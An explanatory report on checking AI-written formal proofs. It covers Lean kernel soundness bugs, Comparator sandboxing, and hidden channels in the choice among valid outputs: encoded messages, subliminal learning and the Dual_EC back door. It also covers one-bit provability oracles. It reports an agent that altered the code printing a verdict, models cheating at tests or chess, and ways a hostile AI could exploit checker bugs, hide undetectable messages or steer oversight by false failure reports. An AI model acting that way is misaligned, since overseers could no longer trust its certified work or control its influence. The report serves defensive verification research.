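People can also compare two translations of the same theorem, as they can with two specifications. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs that their judges had accepted, and automated provers proved 113 of them equivalent. The other 70 may be equivalent too, since the search for proofs had a limit. But equivalent translations can share a mistake, such as allowing 0 in Fermat's Last Theorem.

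AI judges are quick but unreliable. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 cases from real Lean projects, and the best model they tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of them correctly. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a model judges whether a Lean statement matches the paper and a separate, ordinary program checks whether its proof is complete, so the model's mistakes can't make an incomplete proof count as complete. The tool classified about 92% of 98 items correctly. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, 17.9% of the items reported as fully formalized were not. GPT-6 Sol made no such false reports, but it recognised only about half of the fully formalized items, and there were only seven of these.

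A judge with a fixed error rate also becomes less useful as translations improve. Suppose it rejects 10% of faithful statements and misses 10% of unfaithful ones. If 10 statements out of 1,000 are unfaithful, it catches 9 and also rejects 99 faithful ones, so only about 8% of the statements it rejects are unfaithful. People who get used to false alarms may start to ignore the judge's rejections.

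All these figures describe honest mistakes. A producer that wanted to get a misstatement past a judge could try thousands of versions on a copy of the judge and submit one that passed, so an AI auditor's objections are worth more than its approval. If the auditor reports that *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 refutes a statement, anyone can check the arithmetic without trusting the auditor, whereas a report of no problems gives them nothing to check. Browning and colleagues asked their auditors for errors and for proofs or disproofs of special cases, and then reviewed the findings themselves.

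### A review procedure

The following order puts the reading before the proof, so that the producer has no influence over what it must prove.

1. Choose a statement that others have already examined, or have someone other than the producer write one.
2. Use Mathlib's definitions where possible. List every other definition that the statement depends on, and read them all.
3. Look for common traps: whether 0 counts, the order of "for every" and "there is", and the default values of subtraction, division, inverses and smallest elements.
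4. Prove simple facts about each new definition. Then find an example that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, to make sure that they don't contradict each other.
5. Ask several AI systems for faults, easy proofs and disproofs, and check whatever they find.
6. Ask someone who hasn't seen the original to put the formal statement into words, and ask an expert whether that is the intended theorem.
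7. Freeze the statement, then let the producer look for a proof. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems works this way: people review each problem first, and a tool called Comparator later checks the submitted solutions.
8. Compile the code in isolation from other files, since unknown code could delete them. This was not easy for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
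9. Claim only what the formal statement covers, and tell readers which parts of any accompanying paper have no certificate.

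## Making the proof checker hold against a hostile author

A faithful statement is of little use if the checker will accept an invalid proof of it. For most of the history of proof assistants, their users have been honest and have written ordinary proofs, so a kernel flaw that appears only in an unusual combination of features can stay hidden for years. If an honest proof does run into the flaw, its theorem is probably true anyway. A hostile author looks for the unusual combination and uses it to prove something false.

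If the kernel accepts one false theorem, an author can use it to prove any statement. Suppose the kernel accepts both "P" and "not P". From "P" it follows that "P or Q" is true, whatever Q is. Since "not P" rules out P, Q must be true. A soundness bug in how the kernel handles some obscure data type could therefore let whoever finds it "prove" that any program meets its specification.

Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that people found very few soundness bugs in Lean for many years, but that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. AI systems were also writing more and larger proofs, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug because that was easier than proving the theorem.

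### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. In July 2026, the conjecture had been open for nearly a century.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, written with AI assistance. The disproof was wrong, as Lean's chief architect explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). But it had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of "False", a statement that should never have a proof, and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

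The error was a missing type check. Lean requires every expression to have the type its position calls for, such as a number where a function expects a number. It also lets users define new types, including nested ones, such as a tree made of a label and a list of smaller trees. When the kernel processed certain nested types, it dropped some of their arguments before checking them. The fix makes the kernel check those arguments, and a later change adds a stricter test of how they behave.

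nanoda did make that check, but it had an unrelated bug, a missing check of a name in a different kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and the fix came out a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for such types is a port of the kernel's.

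### The search for more bugs

Lean's developers had fixed another soundness bug three days before Kumar's disproof appeared. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several more programming mistakes, which the developers also fixed.

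Other proof assistants have had the same trouble. In March 2026 researchers using Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. In August the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities listed another logical inconsistency in Rocq, involving recursive functions. Vasilev (2026), in *CVE-2026-72705 rocq*, reported it to the makers of the Linux distribution Fedora, who rated its severity medium and released corrected packages by early October. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counts 83 reported proofs of "False" in the proof assistant Agda, 9 of them still open at the time. One reader replied that Lean's weaknesses came from a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty. The quick repairs in 2026 support that reply, but they don't help anyone who had already relied on a false theorem.

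In the cases where the finder is known, a person had set out to look for bugs. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" in which someone made an agent look sneaky. Rute wrote in December 2025 that AI systems rarely exploited Lean's quirks, but that this could happen more often. Cruder cheating has occurred, as with the model that learned to add the assumption "false" to its programs.

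Breitner's observation is good evidence about the models people have used so far, but weaker evidence about a system with bad goals, which would have reason to save a kernel bug for a theorem that mattered. Relying only on certified outputs is meant to work without a judgement about the author's inclinations, so the checker has to withstand an author that looks for bugs.

### The arithmetic of several checkers

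The obvious defence is to run more than one checker. If two checkers each wrongly accept 1% of faulty proofs, and their errors are independent, a faulty proof picked at random gets past both with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

The 1-in-10,000 figure holds for accidental errors, but a hostile author chooses the proof and needs only one that fools both checkers. Among 50,000 random faulty proofs, the chance that at least one fools both is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3%. With five such checkers, only one faulty proof in 10 billion gets past them all, but a trillion candidates would still contain about 100. An author who understands the checkers' bugs can write such a proof directly instead of searching through candidates.

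Extra checkers still help, because the author needs a usable bug in every one of them. If each checker independently has a one in five chance of containing a bug that the author can find, the chance that all of them do is 1/25 for two checkers and 1/3,125 for five. Even then, the author has to exploit all the bugs with a single proof. That may be impossible, although the Collatz disproof exploited bugs in two checkers at once.

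This calculation assumes that the checkers fail independently, which is doubtful. lean4lean's bug came with the code copied from Lean's kernel, so running it alongside the kernel would have given no protection in July. Programmers who work separately may also make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a design. A producer that can find a bug in one checker can probably find bugs in others, so the chances of fooling each checker rise together as the producer becomes more capable.

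The calculation also assumes that people accept a proof only if every checker accepts it. Under that rule, one checker with no soundness bug is enough to stop every false proof. But a checker that rejects a valid proof, or can't process it, delays the result until somebody finds out why.

### The dispute over independent checkers

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that separate checkers are worthwhile. They require the software to store every proof in full, which uses a lot of memory. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published two days after the Collatz fix, he compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either. He writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

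Paulson would rather put less into the kernel. Lean's kernel has rules for nested types built in. Isabelle and its relatives start from a few axioms and construct such types from them outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. The construction is laborious, but the developers only have to do it once. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He concedes that Isabelle has had more bugs than HOL Light and HOL4.

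De Moura, by contrast, argues from the same case that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false disproof needed two different bugs in two programs. He also reports that nanoda caught all the further kernel bugs that Selsam found. This partly answers Paulson, since nanoda would have stopped proofs that used those bugs. But the bugs came from a deliberate search, and nobody had yet tried to pass off such a proof as genuine.

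Stored proofs have another advantage when the author is untrusted. In the design that Paulson defends, the programming language protects the kernel from the rest of the software, and the system doesn't keep the full proof, so anyone who wants to recheck a theorem must rerun the author's proof script. A stored proof is only data, so people can move it to a different machine and check it with a program the author has never touched. If someone later finds a kernel bug, they can also recheck everything the faulty kernel accepted.

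### Keeping the author's code away from the checker

A hostile author can also attack the computer that the checker runs on. Lean files may contain programs that help construct proofs, and building a project runs them. Such a program could interfere with an unprotected checker.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or take over the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For everyday work, it considers the check marks beside a finished theorem sufficient. These show that the kernel accepted the proof, but a theorem that the proof depends on may still be incomplete or rest on an invented axiom. A separate command lists the axioms used and exposes both problems.

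For a possibly malicious proof, the manual recommends Comparator, the tool that also checks submissions to Lean's leaderboard. It works as follows.

1. Someone trusted writes a challenge file with the theorem's statement and a blank where the proof should go.
2. The producer submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that is supposed to stop the author's code from affecting anything outside.
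4. It exports the finished proof as plain data. The remaining steps take place outside the sandbox and run none of the author's code.
5. It confirms that the statement matches the challenge exactly, including every definition that the statement uses, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms.
6. It passes the proof to one or more kernels, and all of them must accept it.

The axiom check also blocks Lean's shortcut for long calculations, in which a compiled program does the calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. Each use now appears as a separate axiom, so Comparator rejects the proof unless the challenge allows that axiom.

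Isolation protects the checker from the author's programs, but the checker still has to read the author's proof, as the two July bugs show. Hulin's bug worked only for code running in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator was safe from it. The Collatz bug was in how the kernel handled the proof itself, so exporting the proof made no difference. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), people could exploit that bug even through Comparator.

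In October, the developers made rechecking easier by adding a command that exports a project and checks it again inside a sandbox (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura, 2026). Its "paranoid" mode uses five kernels: the official one, nanoda, lean4lean and two new ones, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, where the ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer.

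### A kernel with its own proof

con-leche is the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of its own consistency. Breitner began with a different design. On 30 July he asked Claude for a modified nanoda that would justify each step it took in a simpler logical system based on set theory. Nobody would have to trust such a checker, because every proof it accepted would come with a second proof in the simpler system. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

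It is cheaper to prove once that the checking program is right. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory, which means that sets can stand in for everything the accepted Lean text mentions. Roughly, the argument has these steps:

1. Every type in Lean corresponds to a set, and every expression of that type corresponds to a member of the set. The type of whole numbers, for instance, corresponds to the set of whole numbers.
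2. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as an expression of that type. A statement with a proof therefore corresponds to a set with at least one member.
3. "False" corresponds to the empty set.
4. If con-leche accepted a proof of "False", the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

The verification of con-leche rules out programming mistakes like the one the Collatz disproof exploited, provided the compiled program does what its source code describes. It also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent even when a kernel implements it perfectly. The verified program still executes about 31% fewer instructions on Mathlib than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

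The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent after the addition of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals". These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Few mathematicians expect a contradiction in this extended theory, and a producer that found one would also undermine mathematics outside Lean.

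A more practical worry is circularity, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If that kernel had another bug, a hostile author could in principle have exploited the bug to certify a faulty replacement. This would have been difficult, because the author would have had to plant an error in con-leche that survived Breitner's supervision and hide a false step in the proof that any other kernels run on it would also accept.

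con-leche's proof also leaves out Lean's compiler and its runtime, which contained the overflow that turned up during the testing of lean-zip. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The two programs use different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to share a bug. They do share an algorithm and a consistency proof, so a mistake in the definition of "consistent" would affect both. In the arithmetic of several checkers, they count as two for faults in compilation but only as one for faults in the theory.

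### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The new kernels soon had an important proof to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, as a Lean library of 17 million lines, far more than any person could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

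The statement was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so people had to establish only that the library really proved it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the results of a first round of checks on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof was about 62 gigabytes.

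| Checker | Result in the first round |
|---|---|
| con-leche, newest version | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| nanoda | Accepted the proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted every compiled file, after a higher step limit for five of them |
| Official kernel | Accepted every compiled file; still working on the exported proof |
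| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined to give a verdict |

In the last result, the older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped without rejecting the proof, because it used one kind of type they did not support. Stopping is the safe way to fail, but it means that people who require several kernels to agree will sometimes have to wait for a programmer to add support. By the next day, the communities reported that con-ron and the official kernel had also accepted the exported proof, as had several checkers written in other programming languages.

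They had also taken precautions against a malicious author. Someone wrote a separate file that imported only Mathlib and contained only the statement. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export file. The kernels checked that file, so no code in the library could interfere with them.

Sutherland used Claude Code, an AI agent, to run the first round. An agent that runs a check can misreport the result, as Philipp's agent did when it changed the code that prints the verdict. But Sutherland published the exported proof, logs, instructions and digital fingerprints of the files, so nobody has to trust the agent's report. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can build con-leche and repeat the check, which takes under four minutes on a 64-thread machine.

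### What people still have to trust

The Lean Language Reference lists several assumptions that remain even with Comparator and every kernel in use. Lean's logic must be sound, the sandbox must be secure, and Comparator must connect its parts correctly. The kernels must not all share a bug, and the challenge file must mean what people think it means. con-leche's proof reduces the soundness of Lean's logic to the consistency of set theory. De Moura expects any remaining soundness bugs to be mostly in Lean's compiler or runtime, including the code that handles very large numbers, and con-ron is meant to catch those. People still have to trust the hardware, although they can repeat the check on a different make of computer.

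Proof size may become a problem sooner than any of these. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura writes that the current way of using external kernels does not scale that far, and his team is working on smaller export files and on checking a project piece by piece. Until that work is done, the largest proofs may get the fewest independent checks, and a hostile author can make a proof as long as it likes.

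## Measuring the influence left in the choice among valid outputs

Even a sound checker with a faithful statement leaves the producer free to choose among the valid outputs. This freedom can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A choice among *N* valid outputs can convey up to log₂ *N* bits. That is about 1.6 bits for the three ways of writing 30 as a product of two smaller whole numbers, and none for sorting a list of numbers, which has only one correct result.

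Formal proofs usually leave much more. If a proof has 40 places where two options are equally good, such as calling a variable *x* or *y*, or proving one of two unrelated lemmas first, the producer can write 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) versions that the kernel will accept. If the producer and a reader share a code, the choice of version can spell out any sequence of eight letters. In a longer proof, such as the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a free yes-or-no choice in only one line in a hundred could carry about 21 kilobytes in total, or several pages of text. A producer that may choose which of 64 seconds to answer in gains another 6 bits.

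A producer with bad goals could use its choice among valid outputs to send a message or to pick an output that does harm when people use it. The essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a hostile genie that can speak only through a filter. The genie's proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be valid but contain an encoded threat, and its program for predicting the motion of galaxies might be correct but also be a destructive AI. A commenter on the essay describes the danger as a correct answer with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

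A harmful program needs only a user to do damage, whereas a message has no effect without a recipient. The number of bits is also a poor guide to the damage. If one of two valid programs destroys data, a single bit is enough to select it.

### Correct programs with bad side effects

Suppose a bank commissions a program to check eight-digit codes, and specifies that it must return "yes" exactly when the entered code matches the stored one. One valid program compares the digits in order and stops at the first difference. Another always compares all eight. The program that stops early takes slightly longer for each correct digit at the start, so an attacker who can time it precisely can find the code one digit at a time, in at most 80 guesses instead of up to 100 million.

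Many honest programmers would write the program that stops early, because it is the obvious way to compare two codes, so receiving it is weak evidence about the producer's goals. A producer could also waste the bank's computing power by submitting the slowest program that meets the specification. Or it could submit one with meaningless names and tangled parts, so that nobody else could safely change it and the bank would have to keep returning to the producer for changes.

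A producer needs more choice to find a rarer side effect. Suppose one valid program in a million has a certain side effect. If people pick eight valid programs at random and let the producer choose among them, which gives it three bits of choice, the probability that it can choose one with the side effect is at most eight in a million. In general, *k* bits of choice multiply the risk by at most 2^*k*. With 20 bits the factor is about a million, so the upper bound for this side effect exceeds 1 and no longer limits the risk.

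### A random-number standard that could hide a back door

The best-known real case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it a standard in June 2006. Encryption software uses random numbers to make its keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the standard's history.

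The generator keeps a secret internal state. It uses one published constant, *P*, to update the state and another, *Q*, to produce the output. A secret number links the two constants, and whoever knows it can predict all later outputs. The real constants are points on an elliptic curve, but a small version that uses powers and remainders after division by 23 works the same way. If *P* is 10 and *Q* is 5, the secret number is 3, because 5³ is 125, which leaves remainder 10.

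1. The state is 7. The generator outputs the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17.
2. It updates the state to the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14.
3. An attacker sees only the output, 17. The attacker computes 17³, which leaves remainder 14, and now knows the state.
4. The generator next outputs the remainder of 5¹⁴, which is 13. The attacker has already calculated it.

With numbers as small as these, anyone could find the secret by trying every possibility. The standard's numbers have 256 binary digits, and nobody has publicly shown a way to find the secret from *P* and *Q*. But the person who generates *Q* can pick the secret first and calculate *Q* from it. Every possible *Q* has a secret, so nobody can tell from *Q* alone whether someone knows the secret.

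In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop that July, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had rejected a way of generating *Q* that would have made the private key much harder to know, and had not let him discuss the idea in public. NIST adopted the standard anyway, and software makers who wanted government certification had to use the constants it listed.

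In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, described the attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* and pointed out that the standard did not state how *Q* was derived. NIST told critics it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In September 2013 newspapers reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST (2014) says it immediately advised against using the generator. It removed the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014 and issued the final version in June 2015.

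Also in 2014, Bernstein and other researchers tested whether the back door would work in practice. They put constants whose secret number they knew into several encryption libraries and recovered the keys of web connections, in one case within three seconds. This showed that knowing the secret number behind the original constants would be enough to break real connections. That number has never become public, and the test did not show who has it.

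The generator looked odd because it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and its output was measurably biased. Researchers pointed out the bias before NIST adopted the generator, yet dozens of commercial libraries included it.

A later break-in shows how small the harmful choice can be. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in the operating system of some of its routers. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) explain in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that an intruder made the encryption breakable by replacing only a few constants. The intruder swapped Juniper's own *Q* for a different one. A proof that the software computed the generator's formulas correctly from its constants would have held before and after the swap.

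The attack also depended on a choice that Juniper itself made in 2008. When two devices set up a connection, each sends an unencrypted random number, which the protocol allows to be any length from 8 to 256 bytes. Most devices send 20 bytes. The attack becomes impractical with fewer than about 26 bytes, but the release that introduced the generator also lengthened Juniper's number from 20 bytes to 32. Both lengths comply with the protocol, and Checkoway and colleagues know of no security advantage in the longer one.

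### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A producer's choices can also influence another AI system without anyone designing a code. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a trait from training data unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

1. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
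2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They trained a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never saw the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

In a larger version with 100,000 replies, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) found that students named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. Students of a teacher told to hate cats still named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers. For cats, then, the numbers mostly passed on the topic and not the teacher's attitude to it.

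Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student came from the same trained network, called a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the same network to imitate those numbers shifts the student in the same direction. In a different network, the direction that produces those numbers may have nothing to do with cats.

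In later work, transfer was much weaker when the student was a different model from the teacher, but it still sometimes occurred. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small models and counted the students whose preference for the target animal rose above that of every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had started from different random settings and seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points, though one of these students rose by 61 points.

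The effect extends beyond numbers and animals. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used paraphrases that had passed strict checks for preserving meaning. Students' preference for dolphins still rose by about 19 percentage points, and by almost as much when the text contradicted the preference. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student, trained only on number lists from a teacher that cheated at chess, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The chess student also received the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next symbols, which someone who accepts only finished outputs would not pass on.

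Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They generated truly random numbers, estimated how training on each one would affect a model's favourite animal, and made the training ignore the 27% that most discouraged the model from answering "elephant". The share of "elephant" answers rose from 17% to 80%. Ignoring numbers chosen at random instead had almost no effect. The result is preliminary, but it isolates the influence of selection, because no number in the data came from a model with a preference.

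Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artifact of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small add-on to the network. In their tests it disappeared when they trained the whole network, and it usually faded when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained whole networks, though these were small. Fragility makes accidental transfer less of a concern, but it is less reassuring when a producer can test its data on copies of the student and submit whatever works.

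All of these experiments require someone to train a model on the outputs. People have a good reason to train on certified work, since they know that verified proofs and programs are correct. The experiments used numbers, code and ordinary text rather than formal proofs, so how much influence a proof could pass on is still unknown.

### What an overseer can measure

For a small task, an overseer can count the valid outputs and take the logarithm of that number. For most tasks, counting the valid outputs is much harder than checking one. There is also no limit to the number of valid proofs of a theorem, because the producer can always add an unnecessary lemma. Limiting the output's length gives a crude upper bound. For example, a 1,000-byte file can carry at most 8,000 bits.

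An overseer who knows how honest authors behave can calculate a tighter limit on this influence. If honest authors call the variable *x* 90% of the time, a producer that wants to look normal has to do the same. Each choice then carries at most 0.47 bits, so 40 such choices carry at most about 19 bits instead of 40.

The overseer can also check how unusual the chosen output is. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. In one family of models, these draws produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. Counting how often each number occurs might therefore reveal that something was odd, but not what it was.

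In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) looked for the instruction that best explained a set of number lists. They scored how badly the model predicted the lists, so lower scores were better. The score was 0.516 with the model's default instruction and 0.410 with the one the teacher had actually received. Their method searches for an instruction that lowers the score and has the model put it into words. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, failed in all 20 runs when it proposed instructions and was shown their scores. Once a student has been trained, Amjith and colleagues can identify its trait from the changes in its weights in nearly every case.

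These tools were built for teachers that leak a trait without trying to hide it. A deliberate message can be impossible to detect. Suppose the producer uses four free choices to send the message 1011, and shares the secret random digits 0110 with the recipient. It flips each digit of the message where the secret has a 1, and sends 1101. The recipient flips the same digits back. To anyone without the secret, all 16 patterns are equally likely whatever the message was. If honest producers also make these choices at random, no statistical test can distinguish their outputs from ones that carry a message.

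An overseer can measure only the side effects that somebody has thought of. Timing tests would expose the program that stops at the first wrong digit, but no test of *Q* could have shown whether its author had kept the secret number.

### Messages that nobody can decode

A hidden message can't threaten or persuade people who can't decode it. A threat encoded in variable names, for example, won't frighten someone who reads them as ordinary names. But an undecoded message may still be harmful in other ways.

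But the recipient could be another copy of the producer, which has learned everything the producer has and might work out the same code. Subliminal learning does not even need a recipient that understands the message. Training on the number lists moves the student towards a preference for cats, even though people can find no reference to cats in them. Side effects don't need such a recipient either, since the bank's program leaks its codes whether or not anyone recognises that the producer had a choice.

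Failing to find a decoder is also weak evidence that none exists. NIST kept its generator for years, citing a lack of evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, but a competent holder would have left no evidence.

The reply is stronger when people control where the output goes. If they delete a proof as soon as the checker accepts it, before any person or AI system reads it or trains on it, a message inside it reaches nobody. They then learn only that the theorem has a proof, which is often enough. They can't do this with a program, because they need to run it.

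## Narrowing the output to one bit or one possible answer

A *provability oracle* is a complete design based on the precaution of deleting the proof. An isolated AI system tries to prove a theorem that people stated in advance. Its proof goes only to a checker, which outputs one bit showing people whether the theorem was proved.

### The argument for a single bit

The design is easiest to understand as the last step in an argument. A proposer wants an AI that only answers questions, because that sounds safer than one that acts. A sceptic replies that people would still have to define and instil the goal of only answering questions, and that the system may pursue a different goal if they fail. The proposer then adds a series of precautions.

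| Precaution | The sceptic's objection |
|---|---|
| The computer sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link and no robot arms | Currents in its circuits also give off radio waves, which the system might learn to control |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
| Nobody tells it about people | It can infer a great deal from its own code |
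| Each answer is only a few bits long | The time at which it answers also carries information |
| People fix the time | A few bits seem too few to be of any use |

The proposer suggests using those few bits to ask which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. But the system might choose the policy more likely to bring a hostile AI to power, if it expected that AI to help it in return, and nobody could check the advice. So the proposer gives up on advice and asks the system only to prove predetermined theorems from the standard axioms of set theory. A verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it.

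The sceptic agrees that this might work but considers it useless. People could learn that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, but AI safety researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need, and finding it is most of their work. If the system could suggest theorems, or outline a design for a safe AI and prove something about it, it would again have many outputs to choose from and could hide a trap in the design.

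A one-bit channel can deliver more certified mathematics than this exchange suggests, because people can ask more than one question.

### Recovering a whole proof

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano's December 2010 essay about the hostile genie, describes a way to limit the output to one bit. A filter checks the system's message and tells people only whether it contained a valid solution. The filter accepts messages for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that period ends, so the system can't signal by answering early or late. Each question goes to a new copy of the system. People reward a copy that supplies a solution and punish one that doesn't.

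Suppose a theorem has exactly three shortest proofs, the binary strings 1010, 1011 and 1110. (Real proofs are far longer.) The questions are as follows.

1. Can you find a proof of length 1? Of length 2? Of length 3? The filter reports three failures.
2. Of length 4? Success.
3. Can you find one of that length that begins with 0? Failure, so the first digit is 1.
4. One that begins with 10? Success.
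5. One that begins with 100? Failure, so the proof begins with 101.
6. Is 1010 a proof? Success.

After eight questions, two for each digit, people have the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs. This is a *canonical output*, the single valid output selected by a rule fixed in advance. No copy can fake a success, because the filter has to receive an actual proof. If every copy also supplies a proof whenever it can, the system cannot influence which proof people get.

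For a proof of a trillion digits, this method needs two trillion questions, which at ten minutes each would take about 38 million years. In Christiano's faster version, people find the length by repeated halving. They first ask for a proof of at most half a trillion digits, then, depending on the answer, for one of at most a quarter or three quarters of a trillion, and so on. That takes about 40 questions, because 2^40 is slightly more than a trillion.

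People then add random conditions, each of which rules out half of all possible strings. For example, a condition might require the digits in positions 3, 8 and 21 to add up to an even number. If eight proofs have the right length, one condition leaves about four of them, two conditions leave about two, and three leave about one. The number of conditions needed is at most about a trillion, so people can find it with another 40 questions by repeatedly halving the range. In the last round, the system sends a proof that satisfies all the conditions, and the filter passes on the whole message. This is safe only if no other proof qualifies. Sometimes two might, but Christiano says a careful version makes the chance of error negligible.

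The total is about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours. In replies to readers, Christiano added that the faster version produces a random proof rather than the alphabetically first one, and that "shortest" means only the shortest the system can find.

### Why Christiano withdrew the claim

The filter stops a copy from falsely claiming success, but a copy can still falsely report failure. In a comment on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, jsteinhardt pointed out that the copies could all aim for the first proof that contains a harmful message and report failure whenever a question ruled that proof out. Suppose that in the example this proof is 1110. The copy asked for a proof that begins with 10 reports failure, although it could have sent 1010. People conclude that the proof begins with 11, and the remaining questions lead them to 1110. In the slow version, a system willing to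 accept some punishment can steer the search to any valid proof in this way, so it has as much choice as if it had sent the proof directly.

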